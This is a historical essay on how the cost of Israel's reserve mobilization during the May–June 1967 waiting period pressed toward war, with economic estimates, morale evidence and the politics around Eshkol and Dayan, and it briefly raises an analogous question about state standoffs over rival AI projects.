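# The cost of keeping reserves mobilized as a pressure toward war: Israel in 1967, later cases, and standoffs over AI

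## The crisis of May 1967 and Israel's reserve army

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai Peninsula, the desert between the Suez Canal and Israel, and Israel responded by calling up most of its reserves. The two armies faced each other for about three weeks while diplomats tried to resolve the crisis. Israel attacked on 5 June, starting the Six-Day War, in which it defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and took the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights.

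Israelis call the three weeks from 15 May to 5 June the waiting period (*hamtana*). Accounts of how it ended usually focus on diplomacy and military risk, but many add the economic argument that the cost of waiting helped force the decision to attack, because Israel's soldiers were also its workers and the country could not manage without them for long.

### An army of civilians

Israel had about 2.7 million people in 1967. A full-time army large enough to meet all its neighbors at once would have kept much of the workforce permanently in uniform. Israel instead kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, civilians with military training who leave their jobs and join army units when called up. According to Time's *Middle East*, a report written during the war, the regular army numbered about 50,000, and the country could field 235,000 soldiers within 48 hours, roughly one in every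 eleven or twelve Israelis, including children and the old.

Each reserve unit had a code name, such as Love of Zion, Close Shave or Open Window, and radio announcers read out the names of the units the army was calling up. Members of those units packed a bundle, left whatever they were doing and went to a prearranged secret meeting place. The army drafted vehicles as well as people, so buses, laundry trucks, ice-cream trucks, taxis and private cars collected them there. At the tank parks, one regular soldier looked after each tank and waited for the two or three reservists who completed its crew. Helmets, razors and toothbrushes were already on board, and the crew already had its sector and objectives.

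Mobilization means calling up reservists and moving units to where they can fight. In Israel it hurt the civilian economy from the first day by taking away drivers, machinists and trucks, and their absence mattered more the longer it went on. The planners had designed the system for speed rather than for holding the army in the field for weeks without fighting. According to the State Department's official history of the crisis, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out at a White House meeting on 24 May that a long war would hurt the Israeli economy. A long mobilization without fighting would also keep many of the same people away from work.

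Egypt had a standing army and a population of about 30 million. The first 80,000 men it sent into Sinai amounted to about one Egyptian in 375. Uri Avnery, an Israeli journalist and member of parliament who wrote about the war just after it ended, argued that Egypt's president could move divisions around without changing daily life in Egypt, while an Israeli call-up emptied the streets, offices and factories. He probably exaggerated the contrast a little, since supplying an army in a desert costs any country money. But Egypt was mostly paying to move soldiers it already had, while Israel was also losing the work its reservists would otherwise have done.

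### From 14 May to 5 June

The crisis started in the second week of May, when Soviet officials falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. Egyptian officers told their president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that there was no such danger, but he used the report as a pretext, and on 14 May columns of Egyptian infantry and armor began crossing the Suez Canal into Sinai. This account comes from Michael Oren's *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, which draws on Israeli diplomatic files. Oren, a historian who later became Israel's ambassador to Washington, wrote the essay to rebut scholars who held that Israel had wanted the war, so its dates are more useful here than its conclusions.

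Levi Eshkol, Israel's prime minister and defense minister, at first rejected the advice of Yitzhak Rabin, the army's chief of staff, to call up the reserves. He then agreed to a limited call-up on 16 or 17 May and enlarged it in stages. The historian Anita Shapira writes in *Israel: A History* that Israelis at first hoped the crisis would end quietly, with Nasser withdrawing without losing prestige, as he had after a similar move in 1960.

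Two Egyptian steps ended that hope. On 16 May Egypt told the United Nations Emergency Force, which had stood between the two armies since 1957, to leave its positions in Sinai, and U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, agreed to withdraw the whole force. On 22 May Nasser announced that Egypt was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. This narrow passage led from the Red Sea to Israel's southern port of Eilat, and oil from Iran came through it. Israel had said for years that it would treat a closure as an act of war, and in 1957 the United States had assured it of continued passage in return for withdrawing from Sinai. *The "Waiting Period"*, by Israel's Defense Ministry, records that a committee of ministers now voted to regard the closure as a cause for war.

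President Lyndon Johnson asked Israel to hold off, and Abba Eban, the foreign minister, flew to Paris, London and Washington to find out who would reopen the straits. Johnson met Eban on 26 May, offered to back an international convoy of ships, which would take weeks to assemble, and warned that "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go it alone." On 28 May the Israeli cabinet split nine to nine, according to *Levi Eshkol, Forgotten Hero* (Oren, 2003), and postponed military action to give the convoy a chance. Pinhas Sapir, the finance minister, was among those who had urged caution. Oren reports that he feared Israel could not bear casualties as well as the Arab states could.

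The next week went badly for those who wanted to wait. On 30 May King Hussein of Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt and put his army under Egyptian command, which gave Israel a third hostile front to plan for. On 31 May Johnson's officials told the Israeli ambassador that the president could not promise to force the straits open. On 1 June Eshkol, under pressure from the public and his own coalition, handed the defense ministry to Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff, and brought the main opposition parties into the government. The head of Israel's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington on the night of 2 June with the impression that the Americans would not object if Israel acted.

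On 4 June the cabinet voted for war. Oren describes the vote as unanimous in one essay and as twelve to two in the other, where he says the two dissenters later came to support it. The first Israeli aircraft struck on the morning of 5 June and destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground.

### Preemption, prevention and standing down

A state strikes preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively to stop the other side from becoming stronger later. Many writers treat 1967 as the textbook case of preemption. As early as 1968, Harold Saunders, a White House aide, wrote that Israel had launched "a pre-emptive strike, pure and simple", in a memorandum quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

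Israeli officials' statements to the Americans before the attack only partly fit that label. On 27 May they told Walworth Barbour, the American ambassador, that they expected a surprise air attack at any moment, and he replied that American intelligence indicated otherwise (Barbour's report, *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, 1967). Three days later Eban told him that Israel was prepared to accept the American conclusion that no Egyptian attack was imminent, though it could not rule one out (telegram reproduced in *May 30, 1967*, 2007). Oren maintains that Egypt had authorized an attack for 27 May and that Nasser called it off after a Soviet warning.

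Rabin's argument for striking had been largely preventive from the start. On 23 May he told Eshkol that the longer Israel waited, the larger and better fortified the Egyptian army in Sinai would be. In its resolution of 4 June, the cabinet spoke of preempting an impending attack. Both fears grew with time, as did the expense of the mobilization, which makes the fears hard to separate from the expense.

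A stand-down, which means sending some or all of the mobilized forces home without a war, is the alternative to both kinds of strike. On 30 May, Eban told Barbour that Israel would be more than happy to make a parallel pullback if the Soviets could persuade Nasser to thin out his troops in Sinai. On 3 June, Secretary of State Rusk made a similar point in *Rusk to US ambassadors Arab world on Israel* (1967), writing that reversing the mobilization on both sides would be a great advantage. Neither side took that course, but Israel did release some reservists on its own. According to the archive of Israel's Defense Ministry, it did so because the long mobilization was weighing on the economy.

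That release matters because a government that can send some of its soldiers home and recall them within two days can reduce the cost of waiting without going to war. How many it can send home depends on how much warning it expects before an attack. With Egyptian divisions already in Sinai, Israeli commanders expected little warning.

### The claim that waiting cost too much

The daily cost of readiness is the money spent, output lost and strain added by each further day of staying ready to fight. It is one part of the cost of delay, which covers everything that gets worse with each day of waiting, including the growing strength of the other side and the risk of being struck first. Much of the confusion about 1967 comes from treating the two as the same. An Israeli who said that time was running out could have meant idle factories or Egyptian bombers.

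American observers at the time mostly attributed Israel's sense of urgency to the Arab military build-up. The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), a memorandum dated 3 June, described a rapidly growing belief in Israel that it must soon either strike or obtain firm guarantees from the West. It attributed this belief to Egypt's orderly build-up in Sinai, the likely cost of the war and the danger that Egypt would strike first from the air. It did not mention the expense of keeping the reserves in the field. Rusk also wrote that Israel believed time was working against it because of the Arab build-up. Two American documents are weak evidence of what Israeli ministers were weighing, but their omission of the economic pressure is a reason not to assume that it was obvious to everyone.

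Avnery wrote, "Once the reserves are called up, the economy grinds to a halt," and concluded that by compelling Israel to mobilize, Nasser had brought the region to the brink of war without quite realizing it. On this view, Nasser did not need to intend an attack, because Israel had to answer his army in Sinai with a mobilization it could not sustain. Avnery also described a psychological pressure, comparing Israel to a besieged fortress where everyone rushes to the walls as soon as the sentry sounds the alarm.

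In an October 2023 essay, written when Israel had again called up several hundred thousand reservists and was again waiting, Oren argued that the country could not keep them mobilized indefinitely, just as it could not in 1967. During the 1967 wait, he wrote, the economy staggered, tourism died and the army's morale began to plummet. In an earlier essay, he cites the army's estimate from late May 1967 that each day of inaction was costing the country twenty million dollars.

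The strongest version of the claim is that Israel could defend itself against a massed Egyptian army only by mobilizing. Mobilization stopped much of the economy, which was already in recession, so Israel could sustain it for weeks but not for many months. Egypt could leave its divisions in Sinai for much longer. Israel could not safely send its reservists home while those divisions stayed, and it could not make them leave without going to war. Once diplomacy had failed, Israel had to choose between attacking and backing down, and each day of delay made the country poorer and the army more tired. If all of this is right, the call-up itself set a deadline, and the government would have felt pressure to attack even if it had believed that the military balance was stable.

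Neither author goes quite that far. Avnery describes the closure of the straits as a much worse step than the mobilization, one that compelled Israel to use force if its threats were to keep any credibility. Oren says the decision of 1967 came down to deterrence. Both treat the cost of readiness as one pressure among several, painful but not necessarily decisive. The cabinet was already under that pressure on 28 May, when it chose to wait. Between that vote and the vote for war a week later, the mobilization became more expensive, but Jordan also joined Egypt, the convoy plan collapsed, Dayan entered the government and the signals from Washington changed.

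This leaves two questions. The first is how large the daily cost of readiness was in 1967, and how much it influenced the Israeli cabinet compared with the other things that were getting worse. Other costly mobilizations help to answer this, since several ended without an attack. The second is about a kind of standoff that has not yet happened in full. A state might stay ready to act against a rival AI project, meaning another state's or company's effort to build AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power. Would that readiness be costly day by day, as Israel's was, and would the cost favor acting over waiting?

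## What the mobilization cost the Israeli economy

The cost of a day of waiting depended mostly on how many people the army had taken from their jobs, and that number changed a great deal over the three weeks from the middle of May to 5 June. On 26 May, Rabin briefed the Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee (1967) of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and described a gradual call-up of the reserves.

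When Egyptian troops began to enter Sinai, Rabin said, the army moved regular forces south and quietly called up about 16,000 men. It kept the call-up small because a larger one might have frightened people and made the crisis worse. After the UN force withdrew, a second call-up gave the army enough troops in the south to attack as well as defend. The army called up most of its field units only after Nasser closed the straits. Rabin dated that call-up to "the day before yesterday", which was 24 May. Even then, several tens of thousands of reservists were still at home, including the regional defense units.

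One committee member, Meir Yaari, asked why the army had not called up more reservists, since Israel might have to face attacks from three sides. Rabin answered that he thought there was still time. Another member, Yosef Serlin, recalled a different explanation, that the army could not take everything out of the market. If Serlin remembered correctly, someone was already holding back part of the call-up to protect the economy.

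Rabin gave no overall total. Time reported during the war that Israel had 50,000 regulars and 235,000 soldiers after mobilization, a difference of about 185,000 reservists. The round number of 200,000 is therefore probably a little high, even for a complete call-up. Subtracting the reservists still at home leaves perhaps 150,000 mobilized on 26 May. The army may have called up more after Jordan joined Egypt, and it also released some. The large call-up had been in place for about twelve days when the war began, and most reservists were still at work during the first week of the crisis.

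The call-up also outlasted the fighting. Most reservists went home only in the third quarter of the year, and the army kept many requisitioned trucks for 40 to 50 days. Estimating the cost of the waiting therefore requires separating the twelve days of large-scale mobilization before the war from the several weeks of war and aftermath that followed, but the economic statistics mostly combine them.

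### The recession before the call-up

Israel's economy was already depressed when the crisis began. From 1960 to 1965 it had grown by about 10 percent a year, and in 1964 only 3.3 percent of the labor force was out of work. But the country was buying much more abroad than it sold. This trade gap rose from $335 million in 1960 to $570 million in 1964, according to *Resources, Uses, and Incomes*, a chapter of the Bank of Israel's annual report for 1967. Prices were rising by about 8 percent a year.

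At the end of 1964 the government adopted a policy of restraint, which Israelis called *mitun*, meaning moderation or slowdown. The government wanted to cool demand, hold down wages and prices, and narrow the foreign deficit. Time's *Israel* quotes Jacob Arnon, the director-general of the finance ministry, as saying, "We lived for ten years without paying anything."

The slowdown went further than the government had planned. Builders had already put up more housing than they could sell, immigration was falling, and firms that expected the slump to continue stopped investing. Industrial output fell by 16 percent between February and December 1966. Unemployment averaged 7.4 percent that year and reached 12.4 percent in the first quarter of 1967, according to survey figures in the Bank of Israel's *Population, Labor Force, and Employment*. The government had begun to reverse course in the second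 half of 1966 by expanding relief work and easing credit, but the effects came slowly. The Bank of Israel's chapter on money and credit reports that economic activity reached a low point on the eve of the war.

The recession made the call-up less costly than it would have been in 1964. In a boom, a factory that loses a fifth of its workers cannot easily replace them, because nearly everyone already has a job, so it loses orders it could have filled. In the spring of 1967, many factories had too few orders to keep their workers busy, and some of the men called up were unemployed. The Bank estimated that in each of the two recession years Israel had enough idle workers and equipment to produce 4 to 5 percent more than it did.

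*Main Economic Developments*, the opening chapter of the same Bank of Israel report, attributed the country's ability to get through the tension and the war "without shaking the economy" to the slack that the recession had created. The Bank had backed the policy of restraint and was defending it in that passage, so it had a reason to find something good in the recession. But the argument is sound as far as it goes, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the call-up brought the economy close to collapse.

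Measures of the slack in the labor market differed widely. The survey found about 106,000 people looking for work in the first half of 1967. The labor exchanges recorded only about 18,000 on an average day, with another 12,000 or so on relief projects, because they counted only people who had registered and had not worked at all that month. The survey is probably the better guide to how many people could have taken on extra work, but it is a poor guide to how many could have replaced a reservist. About half of the registered unemployed were unskilled, and a laborer could not take over from a machinist or an electrician at a few days' notice.

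Haulage firms had spare trucks before the crisis, but these were no help if the army took them. The Bank of Israel's *Transportation and Communications* describes the trucking industry as severely affected in May and June.

### The fall in output

National product fell to its lowest point of the year in the second quarter of 1967, below its level in the same quarter of both 1965 and 1966. It recovered quickly in the third quarter, once most reservists were back at work and firms had reorganized production. The economy still grew by about 2 percent for the year. The Bank warned that this figure could be off by as much as two percentage points, since its two ways of measuring national product gave different results. Both showed the low point in the second quarter.

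The quarterly figures exaggerate the cost of the wait before the war in two ways. The second quarter, April to June, includes the six days of fighting and more than two weeks of mobilization afterward. It also followed an unusually good first quarter, with bumper harvests and a very successful citrus season, which makes the drop look steeper. But the figures could also hide some of the fall in civilian production, because a rise in army purchases counts toward national product.

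The Bank wrote that civilian demand shrank as well as production, so part of the fall was not due to missing workers. People who expect a war put off buying furniture and taking excursions, and they might have done so even with a much smaller call-up. Sending some reservists home would have restored their labor but not necessarily civilian demand.

The monthly figures for industry are more useful. According to the Bank of Israel's *Industry*, output fell by more than 20 percent in June compared with the previous months and returned to its May level by July. Industrial employment also dropped sharply in June and recovered in July. Industry as a whole did not come close to stopping, even in June, the month with both the fullest call-up and the fighting. Avnery's description of an economy that grinds to a halt may still have matched what he saw in the streets.

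The same chapter attributes about half of the year's 4.3 percent fall in industrial product to the war's disruption of production. This is a little over 2 percent of a year's industrial product, or about eight days' worth. Losing a fifth of production over the thirty days of June accounts for six of those days. The other two were probably lost mostly in late May, after the large call-up began but before the war.

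### An estimate of the daily cost

A simple estimate of the mobilization's cost assumes that output fell in proportion to the workforce. Israel's gross national product in 1967 was about IL 12.1 billion, or IL 33 million a day (IL is the Israeli pound, worth a third of a dollar until November that year). If the army took 200,000 reservists from a labor force of 960,000, or 21 percent, the country would have lost about IL 7 million ($2.3 million) a day. Over 21 days, the loss would be about IL 145 million, or 1.2 percent of a year's product.

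Two of the inputs are slightly too high. The Bank put the civilian labor force at about 927,000 rather than 960,000, and the number of reservists was 185,000 rather than 200,000. Correcting both makes the reservists' share of the labor force 20 percent and hardly changes the daily loss, because the errors nearly cancel out.

The larger mistake is to assume a full call-up for all 21 days, when Rabin described one that happened in stages. Israel's output was IL 12.1 billion a year, or about IL 36 a day for each member of the labor force. The table applies that daily figure to each stage. The 16,000 is Rabin's number. The other two are guesses based on what he said about the units involved and how many people were still at home.

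| Period | Reservists away from work | Output lost per day | Output lost in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 May | 16,000 | IL 0.6 million | IL 2 million |
| 19–23 May | 40,000 (assumed) | IL 1.4 million | IL 7 million |
| 24 May–4 June | 150,000 (assumed) | IL 5.4 million | IL 65 million |
| Whole waiting period | | | IL 74 million |

This is about half of the first estimate. Nearly all of it falls in the last twelve days, so the total depends much more on the guess about that period than on the guess about the middle period. If 200,000 reservists were away from 24 May on, the total would be about IL 95 million.

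Slack in the economy lowers this estimate. About 11 percent of the labor force was unemployed in the first half of the year. If the army called up the unemployed at the same rate as everyone else, about one reservist in nine had no job, and his call-up did not reduce output. Housing made up 12 percent of national product. Most of that was an estimate of the rent that homeowners would otherwise have paid, which did not fall when they were called up. These two corrections bring the IL 74 million down to a little under IL 60 million. Overstaffing would lower it further. Through 1966 many firms had kept workers they did not need, hoping for a quick recovery, although by early 1967 they were laying them off.

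Other factors raise the estimate. The calculation assumes that removing a fifth of the workers removes a fifth of the output, but some workers do jobs that others depend on. A factory can spare a few packers for two weeks, but it may have to stop if it loses the man who maintains the boiler, or if no truck comes to collect its goods. Most reservists were men, and women made up 28 percent of the labor force, so a full call-up took more than a quarter of the country's working men. Trades that employed mostly men must have lost more than a fifth of their workers.

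The effect is clearest in transport. In the second quarter, bus companies ran 14 percent less service on fixed routes than a year earlier, and their business in excursions and other special trips dropped by 36 percent. The drop in special trips fits Oren's remark that tourism died during the wait, though people had reasons besides a shortage of buses to stay at home. Investment in construction also fell to its lowest point of the year in the second quarter. The Bank blamed the call-up and the war, though investment had already been falling for two years.

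The industrial figures suggest that the effects of bottlenecks and slack roughly balanced. In June the army had about a fifth of the labor force in uniform, and industrial output fell by a little more than a fifth, even though that month included a war. Output should have fallen much further if bottlenecks had greatly multiplied the loss, and much less if slack had absorbed most of it.

The same figures give a second estimate of the cost of waiting. Industry lost about two days' output in late May and a little under one more in the first four days of June. If the rest of the economy did about as badly, the waiting period cost between two and a half and three days of national product, or about IL 90 million. This estimate depends heavily on the Bank's rough statement that the war caused about half of the annual decline, but it is close to the estimate based on Rabin's stages, which uses none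 of the May and June output data.

A reasonable range for the output lost during the waiting period is therefore IL 60 million to IL 100 million, or 0.5 to 0.8 percent of a year's product. The first estimate, IL 145 million, is better treated as an upper limit. By the last days before the war, Israel was probably losing IL 5 million to IL 7 million of output a day.

Some of this output was only delayed. The Bank reported that exporters tried to fill foreign orders during the tension and generally delivered the missing goods after the war. It estimated that the war reduced industrial exports other than diamonds by about 5 percent for the year, but most of that drop came from lost trade with Eastern Europe. The lasting damage to a company could be small. American Israeli Paper Mills took a special charge of $137,549 for the emergency, equal to between three and four days of sales, and still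 reported higher profits for April to September than a year earlier (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *American Israeli Paper Mills Reports Higher Sales Earnings Despite June War* (1967)).

The daily cost would have risen if the wait had gone on longer. A factory can deliver two weeks late and keep its customer, but after three months the customer may have gone elsewhere. Firms can also draw on their stocks only until they run out. The May timing limited the damage too, because much of the income from citrus comes in the first quarter. A call-up in January would have taken pickers and trucks when growers needed them most.

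### The army's figure of twenty million dollars

The only daily figure that survives from the time, an army estimate that Oren cites, is much higher: twenty million dollars, or IL 60 million at the exchange rate then in force. Israel's entire national product was about IL 33 million a day, so it could not have lost that much output even if every worker had stopped work.

The figure could include more than lost output, since the army also had to buy fuel, food and ammunition, but that does not make it plausible. According to the Bank of Israel's *Public Sector Operations*, spending on security and related special budgets rose by IL 776 million in 1967. That increase paid for the waiting, the war and the larger army afterward. Twelve days of waiting at IL 60 million a day would have used up IL 720 million of it before the war began.

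Public consumption figures give a looser limit on what the army consumed while it waited. In the first half of 1967, public consumption, which is mostly government spending on salaries, goods and services, was 30 percent above its 1966 average. The increase came to about IL 400 million over six months, which includes the cost of the fighting. If a quarter of that went on the waiting period, which seems high, supplies would have added about IL 5 million a day. The total would then be IL 10 million to IL 12 million a day, or at most $4 million.

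So the army's figure was probably at least five times too high, unless it included losses that nobody has itemized, such as the military disadvantage of letting Egypt dig in. In that case it would be an estimate of the total cost of delay rather than the daily cost of readiness. Ministers who heard the figure may still have believed it, and their beliefs matter more for explaining the decision than what the Bank calculated a year later.

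### The war and the spending afterward

Sapir, the finance minister, put the cost of the whole war at IL 3 billion, or $1.12 billion. The two figures do not quite match, since IL 3 billion was worth $1 billion at the June 1967 exchange rate and less after the November devaluation. The output lost while Israel waited comes to only 2 to 3 percent of the IL 3 billion.

Other totals that could reasonably be called the cost of the war are much lower. After the war the Knesset approved two supplementary budgets, in June and September, with IL 400 million for defense, a seventh of Sapir's figure. Total security spending rose from 1966 to 1967 by the IL 776 million already mentioned, a quarter of his figure.

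The figures differ mostly because they count different things. Sapir's IL 3 billion was a quarter of a year's national product and more than the IL 1,908 million that the state spent on security in all of 1967, so it cannot be a record of payments made that year. It presumably includes equipment that Israel would have to replace later, and perhaps lost production and the expense of holding the new territory. Budgets leave out lost production and record a replacement tank only when the government pays for it. Sapir's figure is closer to what an economist would want to know, but it is harder to check, and as a finance minister raising money abroad he had some reason to give a high one.

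He did raise it. Cash transfers from institutions abroad rose from $94 million in 1966 to $320 million in 1967, and observers believed most of the money came from the emergency fund for the war (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *320 Million Cash Transferred to Israel in 1967*). Sales of Israeli development bonds brought in another $175 million after expenses, up from $11 million. Israel's foreign currency reserves rose by $217 million over the year of mobilization and war.

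The government could not count on any of this in May. Tax receipts fell to their lowest point of the year in the second quarter just as military spending jumped, and in April and May the treasury covered the gap by borrowing heavily from the central bank. In a boom, that borrowing would have pushed up prices, but with so many workers and factories idle, prices stayed level until nearly the end of the year. The recession therefore made the mobilization easier to finance and also reduced the output lost to it.

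Spending stayed high after Israel won the war and the reservists went home. The original defense ministry budget for 1967/68 was IL 984 million, the same as the year before, and supplementary budgets raised it to IL 1,384 million. Public consumption in the second half of 1967 remained close to its level in the first half. The government lengthened compulsory military service, and reservists served considerably longer than they had before the war.

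Much of this money went to Israeli firms. Military orders accounted for about half of the growth in industrial output in the second half of 1967, as the army replaced what it had used and began to buy more at home. Together with the government's earlier stimulus, these orders helped end the recession, and the economy grew by 13 percent in 1968, according to the Bank of Israel's *Main Economic Developments* for that year. The recovery is not evidence for the claim, made by some writers since, that Israel went to war to divert attention from the recession. The recovery also widened the trade gap again and used up a large part of the country's foreign currency reserves.

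A minister who hoped in May that attacking would relieve the economy would have been right about the workers and trucks but wrong about the defense budget.

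## Public morale during the waiting period

The mobilization also strained people in ways that national accounts do not measure. Families were missing fathers and sons, shops were missing deliveries, and reservists sat in the desert without knowing when they would go home. Israelis also feared that the Arab armies would destroy the country. Sending reservists home would have relieved the strain but not this fear, so only the strain counts as part of the daily burden of readiness.

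### Civilians at home

On 23 May, the day Israelis learned that Egypt had closed the straits, shoppers rushed to buy food. According to *מעורבותו של עיתון הארץ במערכה הפוליטית ב'תקופת ההמתנה'* (Chazan 2006), a study of the newspaper Haaretz during the waiting period, the army made the rush worse by taking haulers and their vehicles, which left the markets short for a while. The mobilization itself thus added to the fear, but only briefly, since by 26 May Haaretz was reporting that larger deliveries had helped to calm people.

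Two opinion surveys survive from early June. On 3 June, pollsters handed out questionnaires at public events in several cities. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Surveys* (2017), 77 percent of those who answered thought that shops were well supplied with food, while 87 percent said they were worried about a war with all the Arab states. In the second, an interview survey dated 5 June, half said they had shopped earlier than usual. People who attend public events are not a cross-section of the country, and the war began on the day of the second survey. Still, the large gap between the two answers of 3 June suggests that people were much more afraid of war than short of food.

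Most of the familiar details about life at home come from later accounts. An essay by the Israeli strategy institute ICGS (2024) describes commuters stranded because the army had taken their buses, and teenagers digging trenches. Oren adds that civilians gave blood and filled sandbags, and that the authorities stockpiled antidotes to poison gas and drew up plans to evacuate thousands of children to Europe. Calls also went out for Jewish volunteers from abroad. Two days before the war, however, Dayan told reporters that it would be hard to know what to do with them, according to Friendly (1967), who covered the crisis for the Washington Post.

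The authorities also prepared for mass burials, though accounts disagree about where. ICGS names the stadium in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. Ynetnews' *With Iran in the crosshairs, Israel waits in calm, a striking contrast* names Yarkon Park. *Eshkol's steel nerves*, Sofer's article for the war's fortieth anniversary, names Meir Park in central Tel Aviv. There may have been several sites. All three accounts were written decades later, so they are better evidence that the preparations happened than of their scale.

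Newspapers from the time show how quickly the mood changed. On 23 May the columnist Amos Kenan wrote in Yedioth Ahronoth that no Israeli could imagine the Arabs throwing the country into the sea, and he praised the public for not panicking. Five days later he wrote to Haaretz demanding new leaders and calling on Israel to strike, and to keep striking until it had peace.

Comparisons with the 1930s also spread. Rafi, a small opposition party, and writers at Haaretz had already been likening Eshkol to Neville Chamberlain, but Chazan notes that the wider public did not accept the comparison until Egypt's army was in Sinai. By 31 May, Haaretz had announced in a headline that the Hitler danger was returning. The historian Gelber (2020) writes in *ראשית המערכה על התודעה* that Israelis felt in danger of annihilation and believed the enlightened world had abandoned them.

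### Reservists in the desert

Evidence from the time about the soldiers' mood is thin. On 30 May Friendly described the armed forces as "frustrated and bewildered by the uncertainty." Four days earlier, a Haaretz editorial had said that the mobilized men trusted their strength and their weapons, but that waiting required strong nerves. Military censors restricted what the papers could print, and editors thought it their duty to support the army in a crisis, so they would probably not have published reports of reservists losing heart.

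Oren's later claim that the army's morale began to plummet goes further than frustration. In his account of Eshkol's radio address on 28 May, soldiers around transistor radios in the Negev "were said to have burst into tears," which his own wording marks as hearsay. Sofer describes 35,000 reservists in the trenches of the Negev, Sinai and Gaza who, in their third week of waiting, did not know how much longer they could hold out. But Egypt held Sinai and Gaza until the war, the call-up was several times larger than 35,000, and on 2 June, the day Sofer describes, most reservists had been in uniform for nine days or less.

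There are also signs that the army was improving. At a meeting with ministers on 2 June, General Ariel Sharon said the forces were more prepared than they had ever been. He was arguing for an attack, which gave him a reason to say this, but he could also have argued that his men were too worn out to wait. In Sofer's account, he complained about lost deterrence instead. Another general, Peled, protested that even the General Staff had received no explanation of what it was waiting for, and reservists in the trenches are unlikely to have known more.

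ICGS credits the delay with giving reserve units time to train and finish preparing. That judgment was made long afterward, but it is plausible. Civilians who had not worked together as a tank crew since their last reserve duty would have gained a lot from a week of practice, though probably less from a second week and even less from a third.

On 28 May, after Eshkol had left a stormy meeting with the General Staff, Rabin told the generals that the army's chances depended on keeping up its morale. Chazan reads this as a warning not to use the troops' mood as an argument when speaking to reservists or politicians. If he is right, Rabin understood that falling morale was a convenient claim for anyone who wanted to attack soon, which is a reason to be careful with such claims now.

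Only one soldier joined the argument on Haaretz's letters page about the government. Yoram Nimrod, a historian and kibbutz member who gave his address as "somewhere," wrote on 31 May that narrow party interests lay behind the campaign against the prime minister, but he did not complain about having to wait.

### Eshkol's radio address

On the evening of 28 May, Eshkol had to tell the country that the cabinet would give diplomacy more time. Many Israelis had expected Eban's return from Washington to bring a decision for war. Eshkol had planned to record the speech that afternoon, but his meetings ran late, so he went straight to a studio and delivered it live. He was 71, had not slept for two days and had recently had a cataract procedure. He had not rehearsed or looked through the text, which was a page and a half long and covered in crossings-out.

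According to the National Library of Israel's *The Prime Minister's Stuttering Speech*, Eshkol got through the first page of his speech with only small hesitations. The second page began with a sentence about withdrawing the Egyptian forces from the border, in which his aide, Adi Yaffe, had crossed out "withdrawing" and written "moving" by hand. Eshkol lost his way there and whispered to Yaffe, "What does it say?" Yaffe signaled to him to keep going. An engineer cut the sound for seven seconds, and then Eshkol finished the speech. The broadcast lasted a little over three minutes.

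The surviving recording does not include the whisper or the silence. The account of both comes from Yigal Lossin, who was in the engineers' booth and described them in an interview years later. According to the National Library, Eshkol's staff had them cut for a repeat broadcast that night. Chazan suspects that they were cut by a technician, or by someone who wanted to tidy up the historical record.

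Eshkol's speech went badly. Friendly reported at the time that Israelis disliked both its content and its "disastrous rendition." The evening paper Maariv, which had once strongly supported Eshkol, suggested that someone else should read his lines. When Winston Churchill's grandson, in Israel as a journalist, donated blood, people joked that Eshkol should be given the blood.

Ehud Shapira, who was eleven and whose father was away on reserve duty, remembers his mother crying out in Yiddish, "What a disaster!" His account dates from long afterward, but Eli Aloni, a Haaretz reader from near Tel Aviv, wrote to the newspaper's editor the same night, after hearing the speech. Aloni sent his son to the office on a motor scooter with the letter and money to print it as an advertisement if the editor refused it. It appeared the next morning at the top of the letters page. Aloni told Eshkol to hand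 the burden to someone better suited, and to learn from the mobilized soldiers how to give up a personal interest for the state. A former adviser to Eshkol suspected that the newspaper had made the letter up, but Chazan found Aloni and interviewed him in 2003.

The historian Gluska attributes the government's loss of its remaining credibility to the combination of the decision to wait, the secrecy about the reasons for it, and Eshkol's faltering delivery of his speech. The National Library holds that the trouble was how Eshkol spoke rather than what he said, but this seems to understate the problem with the content. Even a fluent speaker would have had to tell frightened people to go on waiting, for reasons he could not fully explain.

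Three days later Rabin spoke on army radio, and Maariv praised his confident voice for strengthening the trust of soldiers and civilians. Rabin had broken down from strain on 23 May and had been unable to work for a day or more, but the newspapers had not reported it.

### The campaign for Dayan

The campaign to take the defense ministry from Eshkol began before he gave the speech. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, had founded Rafi in 1965 after breaking with Eshkol and their party, Mapai. On 21 May, before Egypt closed the straits, he told Rafi's members of parliament that their aim was to make Dayan minister of defense. Haaretz had demanded Eshkol's removal as early as March, and its economics editor belonged to Rafi. The crisis gave these opponents a much larger audience.

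The main independent newspapers also began pressing for changes in the government within days of each other. On 23 May the editor of Yedioth Ahronoth compared the government's conduct to Munich and called for an emergency government, and on 24 May Maariv asked for a small war cabinet. On 25 May Haaretz published an editorial about strengthening the "power of decision," but it did not say who should join the government or what they should decide. By 29 May Haaretz was calling for Ben-Gurion to become prime minister and Dayan minister of defense, leaving Eshkol to handle civilian affairs.

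Haaretz reached only about 15 percent of urban Jewish readers, against 43 percent for Maariv, according to 1971 figures, but politicians and senior officials read it. It also printed anonymous front-page advertisements for an emergency government. About 60 percent of the letters it published supported its position, and its editors put supportive ones at the top, so the letters are a poor guide to public opinion. Newspapers close to the governing parties responded with criticism on 31 May. One of them, LaMerhav, wrote that the only war Haaretz was ready for was one to bring down the government.

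Some of the street protest was also organized. Oren describes wives and mothers of mobilized soldiers outside the prime minister's office on 27 May, calling for Dayan. On 1 June women demonstrated outside Mapai's headquarters in Tel Aviv. They said they had come spontaneously, but Rafi had arranged the demonstration and most of them were party members. Haaretz reported about a hundred women, while Yedioth Ahronoth reported a few dozen, who were disappointed that so few had come. A women's petition for Dayan drew more support, with thousands of signatures in a day if Haaretz's figure is right. Soldiers' families had the most direct reason to resent a long call-up, but the recorded demand was for a different minister, not for the men's return.

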